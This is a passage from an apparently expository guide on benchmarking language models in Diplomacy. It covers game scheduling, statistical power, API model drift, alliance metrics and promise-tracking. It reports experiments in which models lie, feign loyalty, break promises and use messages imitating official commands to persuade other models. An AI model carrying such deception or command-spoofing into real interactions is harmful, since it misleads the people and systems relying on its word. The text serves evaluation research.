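Fixing *a* at 1 and letting *b* run from 0 to 6 gives the simple rotation. Letting *a* run from 1 to 6 as well gives 42 games, in which any two models play every possible pairing of powers once. For example, each model plays France once against the other's Germany. An evaluator who can't run 42 games can use one or two values of *a* and report which pairings are missing.

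Each model should also play some games against copies of itself, with the same prompts and scoring. These games are a control for behaviour and shouldn't count towards the ranking. If a model attacks its allies about equally often in self-play and at mixed tables, the behaviour probably comes from the model rather than its opponents. If it betrays other models but not its copies, or the reverse, an average over all games would hide this important difference.

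Finally, the evaluator should break down each model's results by the strength of its opponents, whether another model from the same company was playing, and which models were its neighbours. Neighbours matter because a strong Germany affects France far more than a strong Turkey does. To test whether a single ranking is enough, the evaluator can keep six models in their seats and replace only the seventh. If changing the model that plays Turkey repeatedly reverses the order of the models playing France and Germany, those two models have no fixed order, and the evaluator should report both results.

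## Running enough games, and making them repeatable

Even with a fair schedule of seats and opponents, a test needs enough games, because Diplomacy results vary widely and a ranking based on too few games mostly reflects luck. Many models also run on a company's servers, where the company may change them, so a test repeated a few months later may not be testing the same system.

### The France benchmark

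In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, each model played France 20 times, at a total cost of $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3. These were the average Game Scores in mid-2025:

| Model | Game Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
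| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The table is now out of date. By November 2026, o3 ranked only 25th of 39 models in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten games, none of them Diplomacy. But the table's scores are still useful for working out how many games a comparison needs.

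The paper doesn't define its ± figures, but they appear to be 95% confidence intervals, because that reading reproduces the reported p-value of 0.79 for o3's 0.65-point lead over Kimi-K2. Dividing the figures by 1.96 gives standard errors of 1.58 for o3 and 1.89 for Kimi-K2. The standard error of the gap is then √(1.58² + 1.89²) = 2.46, so a lead of 0.65 gives p = 0.79. Treating the ± figures as standard errors would give a p-value of about 0.89, and treating them as standard deviations would give about 0.55.

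Multiplying each standard error by √20 gives the standard deviation of single-game scores, about 7.1 points for o3 and 8.4 for Kimi-K2. A typical game therefore differs from the model's average by seven or eight points, more than ten times the gap between the two models.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of *d* points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of games needed for each model is approximately:

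n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. For a two-point gap between models as variable as o3 and Kimi-K2, n = 7.84 × (7.1² + 8.4²) / 4, or about 240 games each. At $12.50 a game, o3's games would cost $3,000.

| Real gap in Game Score | Games per model | Cost for o3 |
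|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 20 | $250 |
| 4 points | 60 | $750 |
| 2 points | 240 | $3,000 |
| 1 point | 950 | $12,000 |
| 0.65 points | 2,250 | $28,000 |

The 20-game design can reliably detect a gap of about seven points between strong models. It is more sensitive at the bottom of the table, where it could detect a gap of about two points between Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1 nano. Scores vary less there because weak models usually survive with only a few centres.

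Comparing all 12 models produces 66 pairs, and about three would look significant at the 5% level even if every model were equally good. After a strict correction for this, each of the top six models still beats each of the bottom five. The order within the top six is unresolved, and even the 3.1-point gap between o3 and Llama 3.3 70B could be chance (p = 0.13). *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found the same weakness in other leaderboards, where close ranks in public releases often don't support naming a winner between two systems.

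The variation also weakens the idea that conversation held o3 back. Its lead over Kimi-K2 was statistically significant in the silent games but not in the games with conversation. However, the two leads differ by only 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 (p ≈ 0.38), so we can't conclude that conversation changed the lead. Scores also seem to have varied much less in the silent games, with a standard deviation of about 4. If that holds for other models, a full-press comparison needs roughly three times as many games as a no-press one.

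Counting orders or messages instead of games makes a study look more precise than it is. France's orders in 1908 depend heavily on the alliances it made in 1901, so orders from the same game aren't independent evidence. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 orders from each of 20 games, and the success of orders within a game has a correlation of 0.1. The 2,000 orders carry as much information as 2,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 183, independent ones. Evaluators should calculate margins of error from the variation between whole games.

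Mixed tables need fewer games because each game tests seven models at once. Six passes through the 42-game rotation would give each model 252 results, whereas testing seven models separately as France would take 1,680 games to give each model 240. Both would cost about the same, roughly $21,000 if every model is as expensive as o3, because the evaluator pays for about the same number of seats. Scores may vary more or less at mixed tables than in the France benchmark, so the evaluator could use one pass through the rotation to estimate the variation before committing the rest of the budget.

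Seat strength also affects the calculation. Even in Dark Hex, a two-player board game in Plomecka and colleagues' collection, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. If models rotate through all seven Diplomacy powers, the evaluator should compare the models' results within each power before averaging. Otherwise, differences between powers' prospects, such as Russia's and Austria's, will make the results look more random.

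### When the same model name gives different play

Some variation averages out over enough games. Language models usually draw each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely words. The probabilities can also shift slightly with the type of chip and the number of requests a server handles together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these shifts matter most for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. In Diplomacy, that could happen when a model playing Germany is about as likely to support France as to attack it. The paper concludes that these shifts are unlikely to explain differences in benchmark scores between models.

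Individual games are still hard to repeat. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set it. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 on the same software task all had success rates close to 96%. Results on separate questions can therefore be consistent across runs, but in a Diplomacy game, a different order in 1901 changes every later prompt. An evaluator should aim to reproduce the average and spread of many games rather than one particular game.

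Running more games won't correct for a change in the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) spent more than four months monitoring 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a hosted model. Every hour they sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. A sudden, lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that something had changed.

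They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. One affected an earlier version of Devstral-Small, the model family behind the opponents in the France benchmark. The providers didn't confirm any of them, although one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly. Endpoints averaged 0.86 changes per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, any one endpoint has about a 6% chance of changing during a four-week tournament, and the chance that at least one of seven changes is about 37%.

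Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in OpenAI's own 19 endpoints, but Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, seem to have found the opposite. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, which is supposed to make random choices repeatable. With each answer, OpenAI returned a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the system configuration that produced it. Even requests to names that included a release date, which users treat as fixed versions, returned 37 to 163 different fingerprints per name.

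The two findings are compatible. A new fingerprint may reflect a different server that gives the same answers, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint means. Chauvin and colleagues looked at the model's output in an earlier period, but flagged only large shifts. Together, the studies suggest that OpenAI's models may have been fairly stable in practice, but an outsider can't prove this from the model's name or fingerprint.

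A model can also change a lot while keeping the same name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. In a Diplomacy test that week, GPT-4o might have seemed remarkably loyal to its allies or easy to persuade, and nobody could have reproduced the result a week later.

Providers can change how a model plays without replacing it. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists undocumented settings that honest providers use, including temperature adjustments, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words. A repetition penalty could cause problems in a game whose orders repeat the same province names. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some differences between runs to a date hidden in the system prompt. When its researchers fixed the date, the model gave identical outputs each time.

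Routing services also make games harder to repeat, because they can send requests for one open model to several hosts. DeepInfra's *Devstral-Small-2507* page lists the model with its weights stored in 8 bits each, half the usual 16. Another host may use the 16-bit version, so an evaluator should choose one host and format and prevent automatic switching.

A model set to reason at length can also exceed the harness's 30-second time limit. In Plomecka and colleagues' chess games, o3 generated an average of about 19,600 tokens a turn, which would take more than three minutes at 100 tokens a second. A Diplomacy turn may need less reasoning, but delays on a busy server could still make a good player appear passive. The evaluator should log response times and rerun any turn in which the server caused the delay.

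A change in the model judge can alter results even when the players behave the same way. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises and decide whether France kept them, and a stricter judge would raise the measured betrayal rate. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in the version of GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's Azure between June and December 2025. To check for this, an evaluator can have the judge label the same saved messages at the start and end of the study. If the labels have shifted, a single version of the judge should relabel all the messages.

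Providers eventually withdraw the models that were tested. According to Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters*, OpenAI will remove the April 2025 version of o3, the benchmark's top entry, from its own service on 11 December 2026, and nobody will be able to rerun it there after that. Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.1* (2025) page lists the model as deprecated since February 2026, but anyone who saved its weights can keep using it.

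Two precautions limit the damage during a study. The first is to alternate games between models. If all of o3's games were played in May and all of Kimi-K2's in June, any change in between could be mistaken for a difference between the models. The second is to run a drift check before, during and after the tournament. Chauvin and colleagues' test would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large routing service returned the probabilities it needs. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs only text. It looks for prompts on which a model is about equally likely to give different answers, so that even a small change to the model affects which answer it gives.

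An open-weight baseline also checks the rest of the setup. The evaluator saves the weights of a model such as Mistral-Small, runs it on the same hardware each time, and includes it in every batch of games. Comparing two 20-game batches would reveal a shift of about 2.2 points, based on the spread in the France benchmark, and each batch would cost roughly $15. But a fault that hurts strong players may not affect a model that barely expands, so a stronger open model should play some of the baseline games too.

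### What a reproduction found

The scorable negotiation game LLM-Deliberation shows why outsiders need more than a paper's final scores to repeat the work. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) reran it with ten games per model. The published code lacked the prompts for the experiment testing which reasoning steps help, so the team had to reconstruct them. They also found a bug in the game-analysis code. By their count, 77 of the 720 possible deals pass in the base game, while the original paper reported 55.

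Much of the original pattern held. Larger models generally did better, and the prompt made a big difference. GPT-4o mini reached a passing deal in 30% of games when the prompt prescribed no reasoning steps and in 70% to 80% when it prescribed various combinations of them.

But a new control changed what the scores seemed to mean. García and colleagues had the party that makes the final offer propose a deal using only the public description of the game, without hearing from anyone. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 90% of these games with one attempt at reasoning and 80% with six, compared with 80% when all six parties talked. The description reveals a lot about what the parties want. For example, it mentions that the environmental group fears for dolphins and sea lions, so a player can guess which options the group will reject.

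García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't measure communication or negotiation. Ten games are too few to show that talking made no difference, since eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 44% and 97%. But nine successes with the other parties silent add to the evidence from the language-free program that a high score doesn't require conversation. The control requires very few resources and would have been useful in the original study.

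The reproduction also found formatting errors that looked like poor negotiation. The game's software used tags to separate a model's private notes from its public message. A small Qwen model often wrote a heading instead of the required tag, and the software could not read its deals in 60% of experiments. Llama 3.1 8B made formatting errors in 38.8% of its answers, which could expose its private plans to the other parties.

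Errors like these can also distort comparisons. Albayaydh and Zhao at first thought that free-form negotiation did much worse than a structured format. Because they had kept the transcripts, they could go back and find that their software had misread some outcomes. The corrected success rate for free-form talks was about 97%, close to the 100% for structured ones.

### Spending games on close comparisons

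Giving every pair of models the same number of games wastes money on obvious mismatches. Plomecka and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, devised a scheduler that stops scheduling games between two models once there is enough evidence of which is better. They used it for 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker and a two-player bargaining game.

The scheduler estimates skill with a Bradley–Terry model, the two-player version of the formula behind the Agent Island ratings. It then divides the estimated skill gap, on a logarithmic scale, by its standard error and converts the result into a confidence *q* that the order is right. Up to a confidence of 0.95, the pair keeps its full target number of games. Above that, the scheduler keeps only this fraction:

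Fraction kept = 1 − ((q − 0.95) / 0.05)³

In poker, each pair of models starts with a target of 100 matches in each seating order. The target falls to 78 when confidence in the pair's ranking reaches 98%, and to 48 at 99%. It rises again if later results make the ranking less certain. Where the starting position matters, the scheduler can have two models play the same random setup twice, with the seats swapped.

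This took 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, a saving of 61.7%, and cut the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. The scheduler counted each match in the two team games as four results, which overstated the certainty of its results there, but the saving was still 61.9% in the other eight games. The savings came mainly from lopsided pairs. Pairs at least 500 Elo points apart used 15.5% of their allowance, while those within 40 points used 95.6%.

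To see whether the shorter schedule distorted the ranking, the researchers replayed it on a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games. Using 1,462 of those games, the scheduler recovered the full tournament's top five models every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly did so 54.5% of the time. The researchers could make this check with real results only for chess.

None of the ten games has more than two sides, so the method needs adapting for Diplomacy, where five other models can affect the result between any two being compared. An evaluator could choose line-ups that contain several unresolved pairs and keep rotating the seats, but should fill the seats at random in some games. Otherwise, the strongest models would mostly play one another, and their scores would depend on that unusual set of opponents.

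The France benchmark is easier to adapt because each model plays separately against the same opponents. After 20 games each, the evaluator could stop testing the five lowest-scoring models and continue to 240 games for the other seven. That would take 1,780 games instead of 2,880. It would not reduce the number of games needed to compare o3 and Kimi-K2, because close pairs need all 240.

Stopping early also raises the risk of declaring a false winner if the evaluator tests for significance after every few games and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Plomecka and colleagues use their confidence figure to guide scheduling and don't treat it as an exact probability. A Diplomacy evaluator can fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring p < 0.016 at each keeps the overall risk of a false winner at about 5%.

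### What to publish

A report on a Diplomacy test should include:

- The exact identifier of every model, including its release date, along with the provider, the numerical format where known, and the dates of the first and last games.
- The prompts, harness version and model settings, including any settings that the provider hides or doesn't allow users to change. Plomecka and colleagues enter a model again as a new competitor when its harness changes, which prevents old and new results from being mixed.
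- The random seeds used to assign powers, choose final years and run local models, with a note that a seed doesn't make a hosted model repeatable.
- Complete logs of messages, private summaries, orders and response times, including each raw reply before the software interprets it.
- Every time-out, retry, invalid order and abandoned game, and how each affected the score. *Beyond Memorization* (2026), a test of reasoning in computer science, sets a good example by counting these failures and not selecting among its results afterwards.
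- Which model played each power in each game, and the results for each power.
- The planned number of games, the rule for stopping, and each model's average, standard deviation and 95% interval, labelled as such.
- The model judge's identifier and prompt, and its labels for the same set of messages at the start and end of the study.
- The results of an open-weight baseline, with a link to the exact weights and a checksum, a short code that lets others confirm they have the same file.

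## Measuring alliances and persuasion

A game log records what the players wrote about each other and the orders they gave. The two often conflict, so an evaluator testing whether a model can build an alliance has to decide which to count as evidence of one.

### Signs of an alliance

The players' opinions of one another are the easiest sign of an alliance to collect, because Duffy and colleagues' harness already prompts the players for them. The orders provide several other signs: supports for another power's units, joint attacks, peace along a shared border, and how long each of these lasts.

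Take an invented example with three pairs of powers over the four turns of 1903 and 1904:

- England and France call each other allies. Every turn, a French army in Belgium supports an English army in Holland to hold, but nobody attacks Holland.
- Austria and Russia call each other unfriendly. Their armies collide twice in Galicia, an empty province between them. In Fall 1904, an Austrian army in Serbia supports a Russian attack that takes Bulgaria from Turkey.
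- France and Italy call each other neutral. An Italian army stands in Piedmont the whole time, next to the undefended French centre of Marseilles, and never moves in.

| Pair | Opinion of each other | Supports | Supports that changed the result | Joint attacks | Turns without a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and France | Allies | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Austria and Russia | Unfriendly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
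| France and Italy | Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

England and France seem to be the closest allies, but only Austria and Russia captured any territory together. Italy may have given the most valuable help, by letting France leave Marseilles empty and use its armies elsewhere.

*No Press Diplomacy* (2019) separates frequent support from useful support with two ratios:

Cross-support ratio = supports for other powers' units / all supports

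Effective ratio = supports for other powers' units without which the attack or defence would have failed / all supports for other powers' units

If France gave ten supports in those two years, its cross-support ratio would be 40% and its effective ratio zero. An evaluator can find the effective supports by deleting each one, having the game engine resolve the turn again, and checking whether the outcome changes. In the paper's tests, a simple count of supports would have made agents trained by reinforcement learning look like better allies than agents that imitated people. They supported other powers more often, but less effectively.

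In no-press games, a support order that changes nothing may still be a signal of the kind *AI Finds A Way* describes, but such signals can be hard to tell from wasted orders. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), which introduced Diplodocus, one expert reviewer praised "accurate support moves" while another complained of "plenty of meaningless signaling supports". In full press, players can say that they want an alliance, so an evaluator learns less from an empty support.

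*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) measures hostility by counting moves into a province where another power has a unit or into a supply centre that another power owns. This measure would not count the collisions in Galicia, which is sensible because allies sometimes arrange such collisions to keep a province empty.

Peace is evidence of cooperation only if war was possible. England and Turkey seldom fight in 1903 because they can't reach each other. An evaluator could therefore calculate:

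Restraint = turns in which a power left a neighbour's undefended centre alone / turns in which it could have taken one

Italy scores 4 out of 4 for restraint toward France. But a passive model that orders most of its units to hold would score well with everybody, so the evaluator should compare the model's restraint toward one neighbour with its restraint toward the others.

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues set a stricter test in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015). They studied 249 online games between people and counted a relationship as a friendship only if it included at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support spanning at least three turns, with no gap longer than five turns. None of the three invented pairs would pass, since England never supports France in return. In their data, a friendship two turns old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had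 lasted ten or more. This may be because alliances strengthen over time or because weak ones end early.

### What players call each other

Duffy and colleagues score the models' relationship labels as −2 for enemy, −1 for unfriendly, 0 for neutral, +1 for friendly and +2 for ally. Most relationships start near neutral and move toward the extremes as the game goes on.

Players tend to dislike whoever is winning, so a raw average would penalise successful models. Duffy and colleagues adjust for this by comparing models with militaries of the same size:

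Adjusted rating = average rating a model receives at a given size − average for all models at that size

A model's adjusted rating is the rating its neighbours give it minus the usual rating for a power of its size, averaged over all sizes. For example, if powers with ten units usually receive −0.8 and one model receives −0.3, its adjusted rating at that size is +0.5, although its neighbours still lean toward disliking it. On this measure, o3 did much better than Kimi-K2, despite usually building a large military. But o3's neighbours were all copies of Devstral-Small, so the result shows only how well o3 got on with one small model.

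Two players can also rate their relationship differently. According to Duffy and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in over 40% of its relationships, while Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher one in about 40%. As models grew stronger, they increasingly labelled everyone else an enemy, while the other players' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. Evaluators should therefore report ratings given and ratings received separately. Matching ratings don't guarantee loyalty either. Kimi-K2's ratings matched its partners' 60% to 70% of the time, yet it broke the largest share of its promises among the four models tested for promise-keeping.

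The tone of messages is an even worse guide. Niculae and colleagues compared friendships that ended in betrayal with similar ones that lasted, and found that future betrayers sounded more positive before the break than players in the lasting friendships. In one game, Austria called Germany's proposal "a perfect plan", thanked it warmly and then invaded German territory. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023), a study of how players build trust, also warns that people can use trustworthy-sounding language to deceive.

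### Turkey's appeals

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion by replaying one moment, Spring 1920, when every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve its standing. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey, while Mistral-Small played all its rivals. The prompt told Turkey to use reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy or an appeal to fairness, and the researchers ran 20 trials of each. They counted a success whenever a rival changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything better.

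Lies and apologies worked much better than the other appeals, which had little success, though lies still succeeded only 11% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek were the most persuasive, and GPT-4.1 mini achieved almost nothing with ordinary appeals. In another condition, messages that imitated an official command shifted the ratings more than any ordinary appeal.

The experiment tested persuasion on only one model, Mistral-Small. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models may respond differently, so the results can't show that language models in general are easier to persuade by lying than by reasoning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dishonesty, because a player who is free to lie can offer whatever its listener wants. The lies may have worked because they contained more attractive offers.

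A changed label may have no effect on the board. A rival that moves Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" can still attack it in the same turn, so an evaluator should continue the replay through the orders and count the attacks on Turkey. The test also needs a control in which Turkey sends only a neutral greeting, because some labels may improve without any persuasion. Anyone repeating the study should check the starting position, because the persuader is Turkey in the paper's main text but France in its appendix.

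One of the paper's case studies shows persuasion that did change the board. In 1903, o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it had a workable defence. Russia took the city and then moved against Ankara. By Fall 1905 Turkey had lost its last centre. Its final message offered Russia intelligence about Italy, so a count of friendly messages would have made this look like a good relationship.

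### Which tactics go with success

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* sorts players' messages into eight tactics, adapted from *It Takes Two to Negotiate*. Three concern the game: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, and giving reasons. The other five are building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts. One message can use several tactics.

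The researchers used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They chose it after comparing three models' labels with expert labels on 128 messages. Clear instructions and examples improved the labels more than the choice of model did.

They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. For a yes-or-no label, it is:

AC1 = (p − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2π(1 − π)

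Here p is the share of messages on which the two sides agree, and π is the average share they mark "yes". The researchers chose AC1 because some tactics are rare, which can make the more common kappa statistic misleadingly low. But rarity can also make AC1 misleadingly high. If experts find apologies in 5% of messages and a judge never finds any, p is 0.95, π is 0.025 and AC1 is about 0.95. High agreement on rare tactics such as apologies and compliments is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise them. An evaluator should also report how many of the experts' examples the judge found.

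The researchers then had the judge label 4,000 human games. All eight tactics correlated with gaining centres in the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation (r = 0.24), but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, so the researchers then controlled for message length. Discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, but reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts were now associated with losses.

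Eventual winners also used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres, most clearly when both had five or six. But a player with a working alliance has more joint moves to discuss, so success may lead to more talking, and the difference doesn't show that talking wins games.

To compare models with people, the researchers had three models write messages at 1,000 points in human games. Magistral, the largest at 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. The models tended to write confident proposals and stock phrases about working together, whereas people hedged, joked and teased.

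Training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought the models closer to the human pattern. But the models never played the game, so we don't know whether sounding more human would win them allies. All three models are also much weaker than current ones.

### Finding coalitions in conversations

In *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify specific agreements. They define an agreement as a pair of orders, one for a unit on each side. For example, France and Germany might agree that France's army will move from Burgundy to Belgium with support from Germany's army in Ruhr. The agreements that players honour form a network, in which France can be linked to Germany and England at once.

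To find agreements, the method first uses GPT-4o to list the places that two players discuss. CICERO's intent model then predicts each unit's orders with and without the conversation as input. If, for example, the predicted chance of German support rises from 10% to 60% when the messages are included, the players have probably agreed on it. A simple classifier makes the final decision about whether there was an agreement.

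The next stage estimates whether the players will honour the agreement. For France, the calculation is:

France's score = value of the agreement to France × France's estimate of the chance that Germany complies

The method calculates Germany's score the same way and multiplies the two scores. A deal that helps only France therefore gets a low combined score, even if Germany accepted it politely.

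Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on 140 human games from webDiplomacy, five of which they labelled by hand. The method found 48% of the agreements in the hand-labelled test data, and 63% of those it reported were real. GPT-4o alone found 47%, but only 26% of its reports were real. For the second stage, they ranked each agreement against alternative orders for the same units. The agreement came first in 74% of the cases where players kept it and 26% of those where they broke it.

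Players gave the expected order in 76% of the 11,008 cases that the method flagged across the other games. This percentage is an unreliable measure of how often players keep promises, because more than a third of the flagged agreements may not exist, and a player may give a predictable order without having promised it.

The method also depends on models trained on human Diplomacy, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not test it on games between language models. In those games, it is simpler for an evaluator to start with the models' private summaries. If France and Germany both note the same plan, they almost certainly agreed on it.

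### Why trust did not bring agreement

Parties may fail to form a coalition even when they judge their partners accurately. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, using a repeated version of the scorable negotiation game. Five parties negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each deal needs four votes, and one party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The others score one another's trustworthiness from 0 to 1 after each game, and they carry only these scores into the next.

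The models soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth game, with two hard bargainers among the four honest parties, 82.5% to 100% of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest score. But having the scores did not significantly raise the rate of agreement in any condition.

The researchers then gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same scores with instructions on how to use them. These are its agreement rates with one hard bargainer and three more flexible parties:

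| How agents judged trust | Scores alone | Same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported good and bad behaviour, and a formula set the score | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Followed a fixed list of criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Chose their own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Without trust scores, Grok reached agreement in 45.5% of games. With random scores and the same instructions, it reached agreement in 55.5%, so part of the improvement may come from the instructions. With two hard bargainers, adding instructions to the same scores raised the rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur well but generally benefited less from its scores.

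The voting rule explains many of the failures. A deal can survive only one rejection, which usually comes from the saboteur, so any honest party can then block it. For example, a party that needs 67 points might reject an offer worth 77 because it is holding out for 92, and so join the saboteur in blocking a deal that everyone else would accept. With two hard bargainers, such near misses occurred in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. The party casting the deciding vote recognised the vote's importance in only 0.8% of cases. These rejections were partly due to the party's assigned role, because the prompt told hard bargainers to ask for more than their minimum.

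A coalition against a leading power in Diplomacy can fail even when a member rightly trusts its allies. Austria, for example, may trust Italy and Russia but send its army after an easy centre, without noticing that the coalition needed that army to hold the line against Turkey.

### Deeds and tone

The best main measures of an alliance are effective supports, joint captures and restraint toward an undefended neighbour, because all three come from the orders. They can still mislead, since two powers may attack Turkey in the same turn for separate reasons, and a failed support may be a formatting error. Games in which the same models cannot send messages give a baseline for such coincidences. When the models can negotiate, their messages and private summaries show whether they planned the moves together.

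Relationship labels and trust scores record opinions. Sentiment scores, counts of tactics and the message labels used in benchmarks such as SPIN-Bench describe how players talk. Kulkarni and colleagues' method predicts orders from the conversation, so it falls between measures of talk and measures of action. Evaluators should compare any of these measures with what the players did before treating it as evidence of alliance-building.

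Relationship labels can be checked with a simple comparison of how often a model attacks neighbours it calls allies and how often it attacks those it calls enemies. The evaluator calculates both rates over every turn in which the model could have captured a neighbour's undefended centre. If the model attacks allies 10% of the time and enemies 60% of the time, its labels help predict whom it will attack, but if both rates are 40%, they don't.

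## Measuring promises, lies and betrayal

Orders show whether two powers worked together, but not whether either of them lied. To measure honesty, an evaluator has to compare what a player said with what it was planning at the time and with the orders it then gave.

### How a promise fails

In the earlier example, France has an army in Burgundy and wants Belgium, and Germany has an army next door in Ruhr. If Germany tells France that England has agreed to leave Belgium, and England has said no such thing, Germany has made a false statement. It has promised nothing, so the evaluator can't detect the lie from Germany's orders and has to read Germany's conversation with England.

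Now suppose Germany promises support from Ruhr and France still fails to take Belgium. There are several possible explanations:

| What happened | Germany's plan when it promised | Germany's order for Ruhr |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere promise | Attack Burgundy | Attack Burgundy |
| Sincere promise, later abandoned | Support France | Attack Burgundy, after a better offer from England |
| Mistaken order | Support France | Support a move from Picardy, where France has no army |
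| Promise kept, but support cut | Support France | The correct support, which an English attack on Ruhr cuts |

The first two cases look identical on the board, so researchers can distinguish them only with a record of Germany's plan from before the promise. The mistaken order can also look like a refusal to help, because the army ends up holding.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deception by language models, likewise separates false commitments about the future from false claims about the world. It lists CICERO's betrayals under false commitments.

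People's lies in Diplomacy are often about something other than moves. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used keywords to sort the lies from twelve human games in which the players had labelled their own messages. The players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, about 5%, and only 286 of those lies concerned moves. A few dozen feigned loyalty or gave false excuses, and most of the rest fit no named category. Sorting by keyword is rough, but a test that only compares messages with orders would probably miss most of the lies people tell.

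### The promise tracker

Duffy and colleagues measured promise-keeping in eight games for each of four models, with the tested model playing France. They used two instances of GPT-4o as judges:

1. The first judge looks for promises in France's messages. It sorts them into defence (non-aggression or protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support (backing another power's units).
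2. If it finds several possible promises, the tracker keeps the one with the highest confidence score.
3. The second judge compares the promise with France's next orders. It counts the promise as broken if France attacks the other player, helps someone else attack, or fails to do what it said.

The betrayal rate is the share of promises broken. It averaged 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest of the four, and 51.2% for Kimi-K2, the highest. The rates varied much more by type of promise. In this table, the last two columns combine the types according to how often each model made them:

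| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | Defence and neutrality | Offence and support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 13% | 62% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 26% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 27% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 36% | 63% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand what they give up by keeping a promise and break the ones that would limit their freedom most, but the difficulty of carrying out some promises could explain much of the pattern more simply. France can keep a neutrality promise by doing nothing, while a support promise requires an exactly worded order that the harness doesn't list. Duffy and colleagues found that models often got support orders wrong when they tried them. The tracker counts a failure to act as betrayal, so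 the 66% to 76% betrayal rate for support promises may mostly reflect incompetence.

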